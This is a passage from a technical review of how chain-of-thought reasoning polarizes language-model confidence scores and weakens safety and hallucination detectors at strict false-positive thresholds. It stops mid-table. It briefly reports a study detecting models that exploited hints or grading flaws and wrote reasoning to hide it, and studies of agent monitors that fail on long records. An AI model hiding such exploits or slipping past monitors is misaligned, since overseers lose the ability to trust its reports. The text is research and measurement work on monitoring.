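The token-probability scores became more extreme after reasoning, and they also got worse at ranking answers. The ranking was worse in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, including the nine in which accuracy rose. The 32B Qwen model's accuracy at naming pets rose from 82.2% to 86.4%, but the ratio for its scores fell from 0.644 to 0.010, which is about as good as guessing. On MathVista, the 8B model trained to reason was more accurate than the ordinary 8B model (80.3% against 63.6%), but its ratio was 0.011 instead of 0.432.

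For the agreement score, Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the share that matched the most common one. Reasoning improved the score's ranking for all four models on three datasets and worsened it for all four on the fourth, pets. They recommend this score for models that reason. In their figures, however, the token probability without reasoning had a higher ratio than the agreement score with reasoning in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The agreement score is coarse because it uses only ten answers, which probably makes its ranking worse.

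The ratio mostly leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show that direct answers are the better choice overall. Welch and colleagues also report the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all possible cut-offs. For the 32B model on MathVista, this was 0.095 with direct token probabilities and 0.046 with reasoning and agreement. The reasoning model was right more often, so there were fewer errors to catch.

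For the self-report, the model saw its own answer and had to say whether it was correct. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no", so it was still a token probability, though for a different question, and not stated confidence. With reasoning, the model thought step by step before it said yes or no. The ratio rose in six combinations and fell in ten. For the 32B model, it rose by 0.220 on MathVista but fell by 0.451 on pets.

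The study also shows that calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. When Gemma reasoned about pets, the calibration error of its token probabilities fell from 0.301 to 0.161, but their rejection ratio also fell, from 0.498 to 0.200. An operator who looked only at calibration would have thought the score had improved.

None of these tasks is content moderation, and the ratio measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas a monitor's score should separate harmful items from harmless ones. The two problems are similar at a strict threshold, because the wrong verdicts among the items a monitor labels harmful are false alarms, and the operator needs them to score below the correct verdicts. But the ratio covers all rejection rates, so it doesn't show how much recall a monitor would lose at a 1% false positive rate.

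### The answer is already in the text

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes its answer, its chain of thought already contains the conclusion. Language models are good at continuing text consistently, so the answer tokens get a high probability. That probability mostly measures whether the answer fits the chain, and is weak evidence of whether the chain was right. In one of their examples, a model measures a 2-inch object as 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but it is more confident after reasoning.

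If this is right, confidence should rise about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues cut off the 8B model's chains of thought at successive points and measured how likely its eventual answer had become. That probability rose along nearly the same curve for correct and incorrect answers. Confidence was also higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers.

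In a more extreme test, the model reasoned about and answered the same questions several times in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. On 200 MathVista questions, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1 after a single round, but the model became no more accurate.

The length of the reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Welch and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower confidence, even after controlling for whether the answer was correct, presumably because models write more about harder questions. The comparison is across questions, so it doesn't show how more reasoning would affect confidence on any one question, but it does rule out the idea that the most extreme scores come from the longest chains.

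The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced every exact mention of the final answer in the 8B model's chains with a mask, then recalculated the probability of that same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The answers stayed the same in the three versions with reasoning, so a change in accuracy or in the mix of errors can't explain the differences between them. The table gives the rejection ratios for questions whose chains mentioned the answer (3,900 in OK-VQA).

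| Dataset | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, answer masked | Reasoning, random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer closed about 94% of the gap between reasoning and no reasoning, while random masking closed about 19%. Evidently the model still had the information needed to rank the answers, but the written answer had kept it from affecting the scores.

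The result is much weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer closed only about a fifth of the gap and random masking made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may damage the steps of a mathematical argument. A chain can also determine an answer without mentioning it, as "12 divided by 4" determines 3. Explicit mentions of the answer therefore explain most of the loss on short factual answers, where the chains averaged about 49 tokens, but the evidence for the same mechanism in longer arguments is less direct.

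In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) ran roughly the reverse experiment on text-only models, adding a wrong answer to the end of a correct chain of reasoning instead of removing the answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Small models seem to copy the last stated answer, while larger ones check it against the reasoning. Larger monitors might therefore be less affected by plain copying. But the 32B model in the vision-language study still lost much of its ranking ability, so a model that resists an inserted error can evidently still rank worse after reaching its own conclusion.

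### When the certainty is justified

Reasoning can also make a model justifiably more confident. Someone who multiplies 467 by 524 at a glance should be unsure of the result, but nearly certain after working it out on paper. A monitor that has checked what a command does may likewise be right to give a score near 0 or 1. Its scores would then be extreme, but its ranking would be better than before.

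If reasoning resolves real uncertainty rather than creating false certainty, confidence should rise more for answers that turn out to be right than for wrong ones. Welch and colleagues instead found nearly equal rises. Separate chains of thought about the same case should also mostly agree, and a score's starting value shouldn't predict whether reasoning raises or lowers it.

The last of these is the martingale property, a basic rule of Bayesian reasoning. A reasoner who starts at 0.6 may well end at 0.99 or 0.01, but should end at 0.99 only about 60% of the time, so that the average stays at 0.6. If cases that start at 0.6 end at 0.99 in 80% of runs and at 0.01 in the rest, their average afterwards is 0.794. The reasoner could have predicted that rise before reasoning, and should have started higher or finished lower.

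He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test that can be run without knowing the correct answers. They regressed the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. The slope is zero if the model updates properly, and a positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from an online debate forum, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups.

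The slopes were small, averaging 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.037, a case that starts 0.5 higher than another gains only about 0.02 more at each reasoning step, though this can add up over a long chain. A separate model judged the beliefs from the text, so the test didn't measure token probabilities. A positive slope could also appear if a model's opening sentences understated the information it already had. But in the forecasting questions, set-ups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores, which suggests the problem there was in the final beliefs. He and colleagues didn't find this link for the paper decisions.

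An operator could run the same test on a monitor by comparing its direct scores with its scores after reasoning. The comparison needs no labels and would show whether reasoning pushes the scores of borderline messages further towards the side they already leaned to.

### Models that settle on an answer early

The average over chains is most useful when different chains can reach different verdicts. Several 2026 studies suggest that models often have an answer before they start to reason, in which case most chains will reach the same verdict.

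In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer at once. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But a monitor's score can change a lot while its answer stays the same. If the probability of "harmful" rises from 0.55 to 0.99, the verdict is "harmful" throughout, but the message moves from the middle of the ranking to the top.

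In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call an external tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. They then took the difference between the model's average activations when it called a tool and when it didn't, and added or subtracted a multiple of that difference as the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in models that reasoned, depending on the model and the task, and the chain of thought often contained reasons for the new decision rather than against it. In one case, a user asked for a song, the only available tool set the volume, and the altered model's chain of thought gave reasons for setting the volume to 100.

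How often this happens depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, they could predict the final answer from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the early predictions were close to chance and improved as the written reasoning progressed. Reasoning on the harder questions therefore seems to have resolved real uncertainty, as the innocent explanation requires.

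Early confidence can be justified, for example when a question only requires recalling a fact. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is associated with flawed reasoning. They cut each chain at eleven evenly spaced points, made the model answer several times at each point, and recorded the share of answers that matched the final one. If this share didn't rise steadily, they classed the chain as prematurely confident. On a commonsense benchmark, these chains had 0.47 logical flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others, and they also had more flaws when only chains with correct answers were compared. On three harder benchmarks, they had only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as the others. The classification is imperfect because it measures the trend in the share and not its level, so a chain whose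 forced answers disagree with the final one until the very end can also be classed as prematurely confident.

Gai and colleagues found more premature confidence in larger models, and also on harder problems after reinforcement learning. The second result seems to conflict with the GPQA finding, but Boppana and colleagues tested finished models on two benchmarks, while Gai and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic puzzles of varying difficulty. On hard puzzles, the models rarely produced a chain that built up to its answer, so training had little good reasoning to reward. Penalizing early confidence raised accuracy on hard puzzles by 42 percentage points, but Gai and colleagues didn't test whether the final probabilities also ranked answers better.

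Early confidence can be a sign that a model took its answer from a hint or exploited a flaw in the grading, then wrote reasoning to hide this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to detect such models in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. For a model that had learned to exploit hidden hints in mathematics problems, tracking agreement between sampled answers along the chain gave an AUROC of 0.923. Asking the model at each point whether its answer would pass gave 0.437, which is worse than guessing.

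Other results show that a probe can mislead, or that the decision does come late. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found that a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. Just before a small Qwen model mentioned a wrong option in its reasoning, their probe identified that option 96.6% of the time, but it identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different Qwen model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the option about to be mentioned. In Garcia's experiments, fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early while the model was generating its reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, a probe could barely predict the decision three quarters of the way through the reasoning (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68), but predicted it almost perfectly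 at the end (0.976).

If a monitor reaches its verdict while reasoning, and different chains reach different verdicts, most of the uncertainty is between chains. An operator can then recover it by averaging several chains, though this takes more runs. If the monitor reaches its verdict before reasoning, every chain may give 0.99 to the same false alarm, and the average will be 0.99 too. This might be why reasoning made the agreement score worse on pets, where a model probably recognizes or misrecognizes the breed before it writes anything. In that case, the direct score may be the only one that still reflects any uncertainty.

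## Safety and hallucination detectors at low false positive rates

Chegini and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on safety and hallucination detectors, measuring recall at a 1% false positive rate, the metric operators care about most. The safety detectors classified either a user's prompt or a model's reply, and were tested on nine public datasets containing 8,474 safe items and 5,548 unsafe ones. The hallucination detectors were tested on HaluBench, a collection of six test sets.

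### How the comparison worked

The study used eight models as their developers released them. Five were ordinary chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The other three reason at length by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

Three more detectors were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3. For safety, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 127,000 examples from GuardReasoner, a dataset that pairs each label with a written chain of reasoning. For hallucinations, they used Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, which another team had fine-tuned for that task.

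To switch reasoning off, the researchers prompted ordinary models to give only the label. For models that reason by default, they started each output with an empty reasoning block, as if the model had already finished thinking. With reasoning on or off, the score came from the probabilities of the two label tokens, which nearly always added up to more than 0.99. Changing the labels to "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", or to lower case, didn't change the overall pattern.

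The table gives averages weighted by test-set size, with direct scoring before the arrow and reasoning-first scoring after it. Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% false positives | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.6% | 58.0% → 55.4% | 3.0% → 2.1% |
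| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 67.2% → 73.1% | 29.0% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% | 75.7% → 79.1% | 46.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% | 78.8% → 80.3% | 46.1% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% |
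| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% | – | – |
| Lynx-8B | – | – | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B | – | – | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% |

Reasoning lowered recall in all 19 combinations of model and task, though it raised accuracy in 16 of them. The losses range from about one percentage point to 26, and they don't shrink steadily as models get larger. Lynx-70B lost much less than Lynx-8B, but Qwen2.5 32B lost more than the 14B version on both tasks. (The published recall figures for the two Lynx models on one test set, FinanceBench, are identical, which is probably a copying error, so the 70B average may be slightly off.)

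### How much of the trade-off is real

Some of the accuracy gain from reasoning on safety tasks comes from the choice of threshold. On ToxicChat, Llama 3 1B was 44.7% accurate when it scored messages directly and 75.2% accurate when it reasoned first. But its direct scores had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.834 with reasoning. The direct scores ranked the messages better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. An operator who sets the threshold on real traffic would avoid this problem.

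In Chegini and colleagues, reasoning affected AUROC differently on the two tasks. On safety, it made the whole ranking slightly worse, lowering average AUROC for seven of the nine models. The fine-tuned detector, for example, fell from 0.884 to 0.855. On hallucinations, reasoning raised AUROC for seven of ten models but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate for all ten. It helped detectors tell supported answers from unsupported ones overall, but they gave too many supported answers the highest hallucination scores.

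The hallucination averages also depend heavily on one test set, HaluEval, which supplies about two thirds of the items. Direct scoring did much better than reasoning on it. If the six sets counted equally, QwQ-32B's recall would be 29.7% with direct scoring and 28.8% with reasoning, and the DeepSeek model's would be 30.0% and 30.2%. Lynx-8B would still lose about ten points with reasoning. So the loss on hallucinations is less general than it appears from the table.

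The best-known figure, the drop from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it, comes from the fine-tuned safety detector, and most of that gap appeared with the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same 8B model scored 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Fine-tuning on reasoning chains raised the first score by 8.2 points and lowered the second by 15.7. One likely reason is that the chains in the training data always argue for the correct label, so the model learns that the label follows from the chain and never sees a chain that argues for the wrong one. But QwQ-32B and K2-Think lost nearly as much on safety without this training, so it can't be the whole explanation.

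The effect of reasoning also depends on how strict the threshold is. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the fine-tuned detector caught 19.8% of unsafe items without reasoning and 3.7% with it. At 5%, it caught 62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it. QwQ-32B detected hallucinations equally well with and without reasoning at a false positive rate of about 3%. At 15%, it caught 84.8% with reasoning and 77.4% without.

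### What happened to the scores

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarized scores. In their histograms for the fine-tuned detector, most reasoning-first scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict is wrong. Direct scoring puts more cases between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes fall in that range more often.

A histogram like this can't show whether the detector still ranks its cases correctly, because the top bar includes both 0.91 and 0.9999. The researchers also plotted QwQ-32B's scores on the logit scale, which replaces a probability p with log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2, so cases crowded near 1 spread out. The plots show heavier tails after reasoning for both safe and unsafe items, with more safe items at very high scores. Recall suffers because these safe items are mixed with unsafe ones at the top of the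 scale. Heavier tails alone would be harmless, as they were for the stretched version of monitor A.

The published figures allow a rough check of how much order survives near the top. Suppose a detector flags some items at a threshold of 0.5, and their scores are otherwise random. An operator who tightens the limit to 1% then keeps a random part of the flagged pile, so

recall at 1% ≈ recall at 0.5 × (1% / false positive rate at 0.5)

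If the measured recall is well above this, the high scores still carry useful information. The next table compares the two for some of the test sets, using the fine-tuned detector for safety and QwQ-32B for hallucinations.

| Test set | With reasoning, threshold 0.5: recall / false positives | Recall at 1% if flagged items were in random order | Measured, with reasoning | Measured, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
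| ToxicChat (safety) | 88.4% / 6.7% | 13.2% | 27.3% | 63.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety) | 95.2% / 24.8% | 3.8% | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| SafeRLHF (safety) | 52.7% / 23.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| HarmBench (safety) | 89.0% / 44.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest (safety) | 97.4% / 17.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 78.1% / 5.9% | 13.2% | 45.9% | 66.2% |
| PubMedQA (hallucination) | 95.0% / 27.6% | 3.4% | 23.6% | 54.0% |

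On ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and both hallucination sets, the polarized scores were close to 1 but still ranked items two to seven times better than chance, though worse than the direct scores did. On SafeRLHF, HarmBench and XSTest, the top scores were no longer in any useful order.

On XSTest, the fine-tuned detector flagged 97.4% of the unsafe replies at a threshold of 0.5, but only 2.6% when false positives were limited to 5%. So about one safe reply in twenty scored at least as high as nearly all the unsafe ones. Either many replies had the same score, or those safe replies ranked higher. We can't tell which, because the study doesn't report the number of distinct scores.

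### A harmless prompt that climbs to 99%

To see when the confidence appears, the researchers cut off each chain after every token, added the opening of the answer field and measured the probability of "unsafe". One ToxicChat prompt asks for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. For Llama 3 8B, the probability started at 9% and fell to about 0% while the chain described a creative and possibly educational project. The chain then continued with "However" and concerns about online safety, vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes, and the probability ended at 99%. For the prompt "Hey, I have a query", it rose from 0% to 99% because the chain treated the message as the possible start of a harmful request.

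The average probability over all false alarms also rose steadily along the chain, for several models and both tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers selected cases by their outcome, and any item that starts below 0.5 and ends as a false alarm must have risen on the way. Showing that reasoning inflates mistakes in particular would require the same curves for items the detector flagged correctly. Welch and colleagues made that comparison for a vision-language model and found nearly equal rises in the two groups.

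The YouTube prompt may not be typical either. When Llama 3 8B scored directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 of the 8,474 safe items. Reasoning cleared 705 of these false alarms and added 63, leaving 453, of which the model had made 390 without reasoning. Reasoning presumably made the model more confident in the false alarms it kept. It also reduced the number of unsafe items caught from 3,854 to 2,901. Anthropic's auto mode showed the same pattern.

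### Where reasoning helped

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations at a 1% false positive rate when it scored directly and 70.6% when it reasoned. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model gained almost as much, and the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models gained 10 to 16 points. The smaller models and both versions of Lynx again did worse with reasoning.

This is because QwQ-32B made very few false alarms on this set. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 12 of the 500 faithful answers (2.4%) and caught 92.0% of the hallucinations. The 1% limit allows five false alarms, so only seven of the twelve had to score below most of the real hallucinations. On PubMedQA, it wrongly flagged 138 of 500 faithful answers, and 133 of them had to score below most of the hallucinations. Like monitor C in the earlier example, a detector whose yes-or-no verdicts are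 already precise enough needs hardly any fine ranking.

When a detector's verdicts have a false positive rate slightly above the allowed limit, a small change in that limit can greatly change recall. Lynx-8B with reasoning had a false positive rate of 4.2% on CovidQA at a threshold of 0.5. Its recall was 57.4% at a 1% limit and 93.6% at 3%, while recall with direct scoring rose only from 68.8% to 75.0%. The same pattern appears on FinanceBench, a harder task with questions about company accounts. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy there from 60.2% to 89.5%, and its recall at 15% false positives from 29.6% to 92.0%. At 1%, recall rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%, so the model's scores still did little to separate its correct flags from its false ones.

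### Asking for a number or for more certainty

Chegini and colleagues also had QwQ-32B state its confidence from 0 to 100 next to its verdict on the safety sets, and took this score and the token probabilities from the same prompt. With direct scoring, average recall at 1% false positives was 30.6% for token probabilities and 10.0% for stated confidence. With reasoning, recall fell to 16.8% for token probabilities and rose to 15.5% for stated confidence.

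The researchers' conclusion that token probabilities are much better than stated confidence at strict thresholds holds for direct scoring, but after reasoning the two are nearly equal. Stated confidence did better on three of the nine datasets. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, it caught 29.0% of unsafe prompts, against 6.7% for the token score. But it caught nothing on four other datasets, presumably because the model uses only a few numbers, so too many safe items get the top score.

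The two scores ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Correlation over the whole list is evidently a poor guide to how similarly the scores rank the top items.

The wording of the prompt also matters. QwQ-32B's token score after reasoning had a recall of 8.1% when the prompt asked only for a label and 16.8% when it also asked for a confidence, even though the researchers did not use the stated confidence to calculate the score. Without reasoning, recall hardly changed between the two prompts.

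In another experiment, the models were told to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least X% certain, with X ranging from 60 to 99. With a 90% requirement, QwQ-32B's reasoning-first recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Direct scoring gained less but stayed ahead overall. An equal shift in every score would have left these figures unchanged, so the instruction must have lowered the scores of safe items more than those of unsafe ones. Perhaps a model that has to justify 90% certainty in its reasoning drops far-fetched dangers like the get-rich-quick schemes.

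Making the model argue both sides helped less. On the AegisSafetyTest prompts, Llama 3 8B had a recall of 44.0% when it answered directly and 15.9% with ordinary reasoning. Recall was about 21% when it had to list reasons for both verdicts before answering, regardless of which side it argued first.

### Mixing the two scores

The study's simplest and most useful fix was to average the direct score and the reasoning-first score with equal weight. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, recall at 1% false positives was 51.8% with direct scoring, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the combined score. Its accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone. On CovidQA, the combined score reached 79.2%, higher than either score alone. The DeepSeek model's average rose from 51.3% with direct scoring to 55.9% with the combined score.

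Polarization helps explain why this works. If the reasoning-first score is always close to 0 or 1, averaging it with the direct score splits the items into two groups, one for each verdict, and the direct score then orders the items within each group. Suppose two items both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.3 and 0.9 when scored directly. Their averages are 0.645 and 0.945, so the item that scored high only after reasoning ranks lower.

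The mix helped less on safety. Among the five ordinary chat models, its recall was higher than that of direct scoring by about one point or less for three models and lower for two. For Qwen2.5 32B it was 33.0%, against 36.1% for direct scoring alone. This may be because the reasoned verdicts on safety added little information, as the small changes in accuracy suggest. Adding a direct score to a monitor that already uses reasoning takes only one more short run.

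### A handful of harmless items

At a 1% false positive limit, a small test set allows very few false alarms. The percentages reported for AegisSafetyTest fit 232 unsafe prompts and 127 safe ones, so the limit allows one false alarm, and recall depends on the score of the second-highest-scoring safe prompt. Gao's formula requires 299 harmless cases for a 1% limit, far more than this set has. The experiment with arguments for both sides used only AegisSafetyTest. The percentages reported for XSTest fit 368 safe replies, which allows three false alarms.

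The averages are much more reliable than the results on individual test sets. One per cent of all the safe items is about 85 items, HaluEval alone has around 5,000 faithful answers, and every model's average changed in the same direction. Random variation in which items were tested could explain a gap of one or two points, but not a fall from 31.7% to 8.1%.

Wrong labels are a more serious worry, because they can make the better detector look worse. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items labelled harmless, but 30 of them are really harmful in ways too subtle for the annotators to notice. A perfect detector gives all harmful items its highest scores, including these 30. If the 30 are scattered evenly among the rest, ten of them will have counted as false positives by the time the detector has flagged a third of the harmful items, so its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 33%. A hastier detector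 that recognizes only the most blatant 60% of harmful items, and misses the same 30 as the annotators, gets at least 60%. In general, if a share e of the items labelled harmless is really harmful, a perfect detector's recall at a false positive limit a is about a/e whenever e is larger than a.

A model that reasons could notice harm that annotators overlooked, so some of the measured loss may come from wrong labels. The study doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. On SafeRLHF, no model reached an AUROC above 0.77 with either method, which suggests that many of its labels are wrong or follow rules that the detectors didn't know. The detectors were asked only whether a text is "safe" or "unsafe", while each test set has its own definition of safety.

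Label errors can't explain all of the false positives, though. The YouTube script and "Hey, I have a query" are plainly harmless, yet the detector gave both a near-certain score for harm. Someone could settle how much label errors matter in an afternoon by reading the 85 or so items labeled safe that scored highest after reasoning. If most turned out to be harmful, most of the case against reasoning on safety tasks would no longer hold.

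### Later tests

The study tested open models from 2025 or earlier. Few later tests report recall at a low, fixed false positive rate, but two papers by Dongbin Na do. For *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained a classifier with 395 million parameters that outputs a label without writing any text. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a GuardReasoner model, which reasons first, caught 10.1%. These figures are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% in the earlier study.

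They don't isolate the effect of reasoning, however, because the two guards differ in architecture and pretraining. Na did run a controlled test, training two copies of a Llama model on the same data with and without the reasoning chains, but compared only F1, which was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. In the same paper, the small classifier tolerated wrong labels in its training data, losing about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of labels corrupted. That result doesn't cover errors in the test labels, which matter more at a strict threshold.

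*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme result for a guard that also reads images. GuardReasoner-VL-3B gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% false positives. The paper gives no matching recall figure for its own direct classifier, so we can't tell how much better direct scoring would be. The reasoning guard still had a higher F1 than the direct classifier for judging prompts, at 78.7 against 75.9.

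Rounding may account for part of the pile-up. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If the program also stored the final scores in this format, it rounded every score above about 0.998 to 1, creating ties between cases the model had scored differently. Logit-scale scores at higher precision would show whether the model ranked the tied cases. The gain might be small, since extra precision barely improved the ranking in Song and Lee's test.

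Tests on stronger models usually take the model's own verdict and report whatever false positive rate results. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests this way whether models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can spot wrong legal citations. Reasoning improved the results overall, but no model combined a low false positive rate with high recall on the hardest errors to catch, citations that name the right case but the wrong passage. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety guards that read a model's reasoning as well as its answers, likewise reports error rates and F1. Neither paper reports performance with the threshold tightened to give a 1% false positive rate.

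A reported false positive rate of 1% can be imprecise when the test set is small. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports a rate of 1.04% for a monitor built on Gemini 3 Flash that looks for errors in reasoning. The test used 193 correct chains, so the monitor made two false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%.

Published measures for agent monitors are averages over the whole range of scores. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models rate the records of agents' runs for suspicion from 1 to 5. They report the difference between the average ratings of malicious and benign runs. For a standard monitor, this difference fell to about zero once the records passed 50,000 tokens. A second method, in which one model extracted the relevant facts and another judged only those, raised the difference to more than 1.5 points for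 most kinds of attack. With 20 runs for each combination of length and position of the attack, the test was too small to measure a 1% false positive rate.

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as a monitor that reasons about another model's chain of thought. When predicting whether that model was about to stop thinking, the yes-or-no version of the monitor answered yes almost every time. The version that gave a score from 0 to 100 ranked the cases slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on familiar material. Both versions reasoned, so the test doesn't show what the scores would have been without reasoning.

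## Graders and search rerankers, where degree matters

Language models now grade text and sort search results, and researchers in both fields have tested whether a model should reason before it scores. Both tasks involve matters of degree, since an essay can be partly right and a web page can answer part of a question. A monitor's hard cases are often matters of degree too, such as a reply that gives half of a dangerous procedure or a document that supports most of a claim.

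Any damage from polarization should be easier to see in grading and search than in safety classification. A monitor's score of 0.5 usually reflects uncertainty about whether a message is harmful, and more reasoning may rightly remove that uncertainty. But a search model's score of 0.5 may mean that a passage answers half the question, which more reasoning can't change. If reasoning pushes that score to 0.99, the score no longer shows that the passage is incomplete.

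### The whole rating distribution

A grading model, often called a judge, might rate answers from 1 to 9. It assigns a probability to each rating but writes only one. Most people keep only that one, which is the most probable rating (the mode) when the model doesn't sample at random. The alternative is to take the mean, weighting each rating by its probability.

| | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Rating 8 | Mode | Mean |
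|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 7 | 7.25 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.65 |

In this invented example, the two answers tie on the mode, but the mean puts A first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean and the mode on pairs of answers where people had already picked the better one. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Prometheus-2, a model trained for grading. A judge earned full credit for preferring the better answer and half credit for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

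Nearly all of this advantage seems to come from breaking ties. When Llama 3.1 8B rated answers directly on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, the mode tied 35% of them. The mean picked the better answer in 69% of those ties, where the mode scores 50%. That adds about 6.7 points of accuracy (0.35 × 19), out of a total difference of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points out of 4.0. Song and Lee found much the same with images. Even on a finer scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's mode still tied 20% of pairs.

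Ties also make a judge less consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's separate ratings of two answers disagreed with its verdict when it compared them side by side. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 23.3% with whole-number ratings to 14.9% with means taken over a finer scale. Part of that drop comes automatically from having fewer equal ratings, since these count as a disagreement whenever the side-by-side verdict isn't a tie.

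The mean only helps if the judge spreads its probability over several ratings, and reasoning reduces that spread. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the standard deviation of the rating distribution. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points with direct scoring to about 0.3 after a brief written explanation (0.103 and 0.039 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1). Reasoning narrowed the distribution in all 12 combinations of model, task format and dataset for which they give figures.

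With only two labels, a model can be certain only by scoring near 0 or 1, but on a nine-point scale it can be nearly certain of a 5. Reasoning on the longer scale therefore makes the mean scores bunch around whole numbers. If answers A and B each had 98% of their probability on 7 after reasoning, their means might be 7.01 and 6.99. The order would still be right, but the gap would have shrunk from 0.60 to 0.02, so a small error could reverse the order.

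The next table shows how often the judges rated the better answer higher when they scored answers one at a time and the researchers used the mean. Direct scoring is before the arrow and reasoning-first scoring after it. MT-Bench contains chatbot answers that people compared.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
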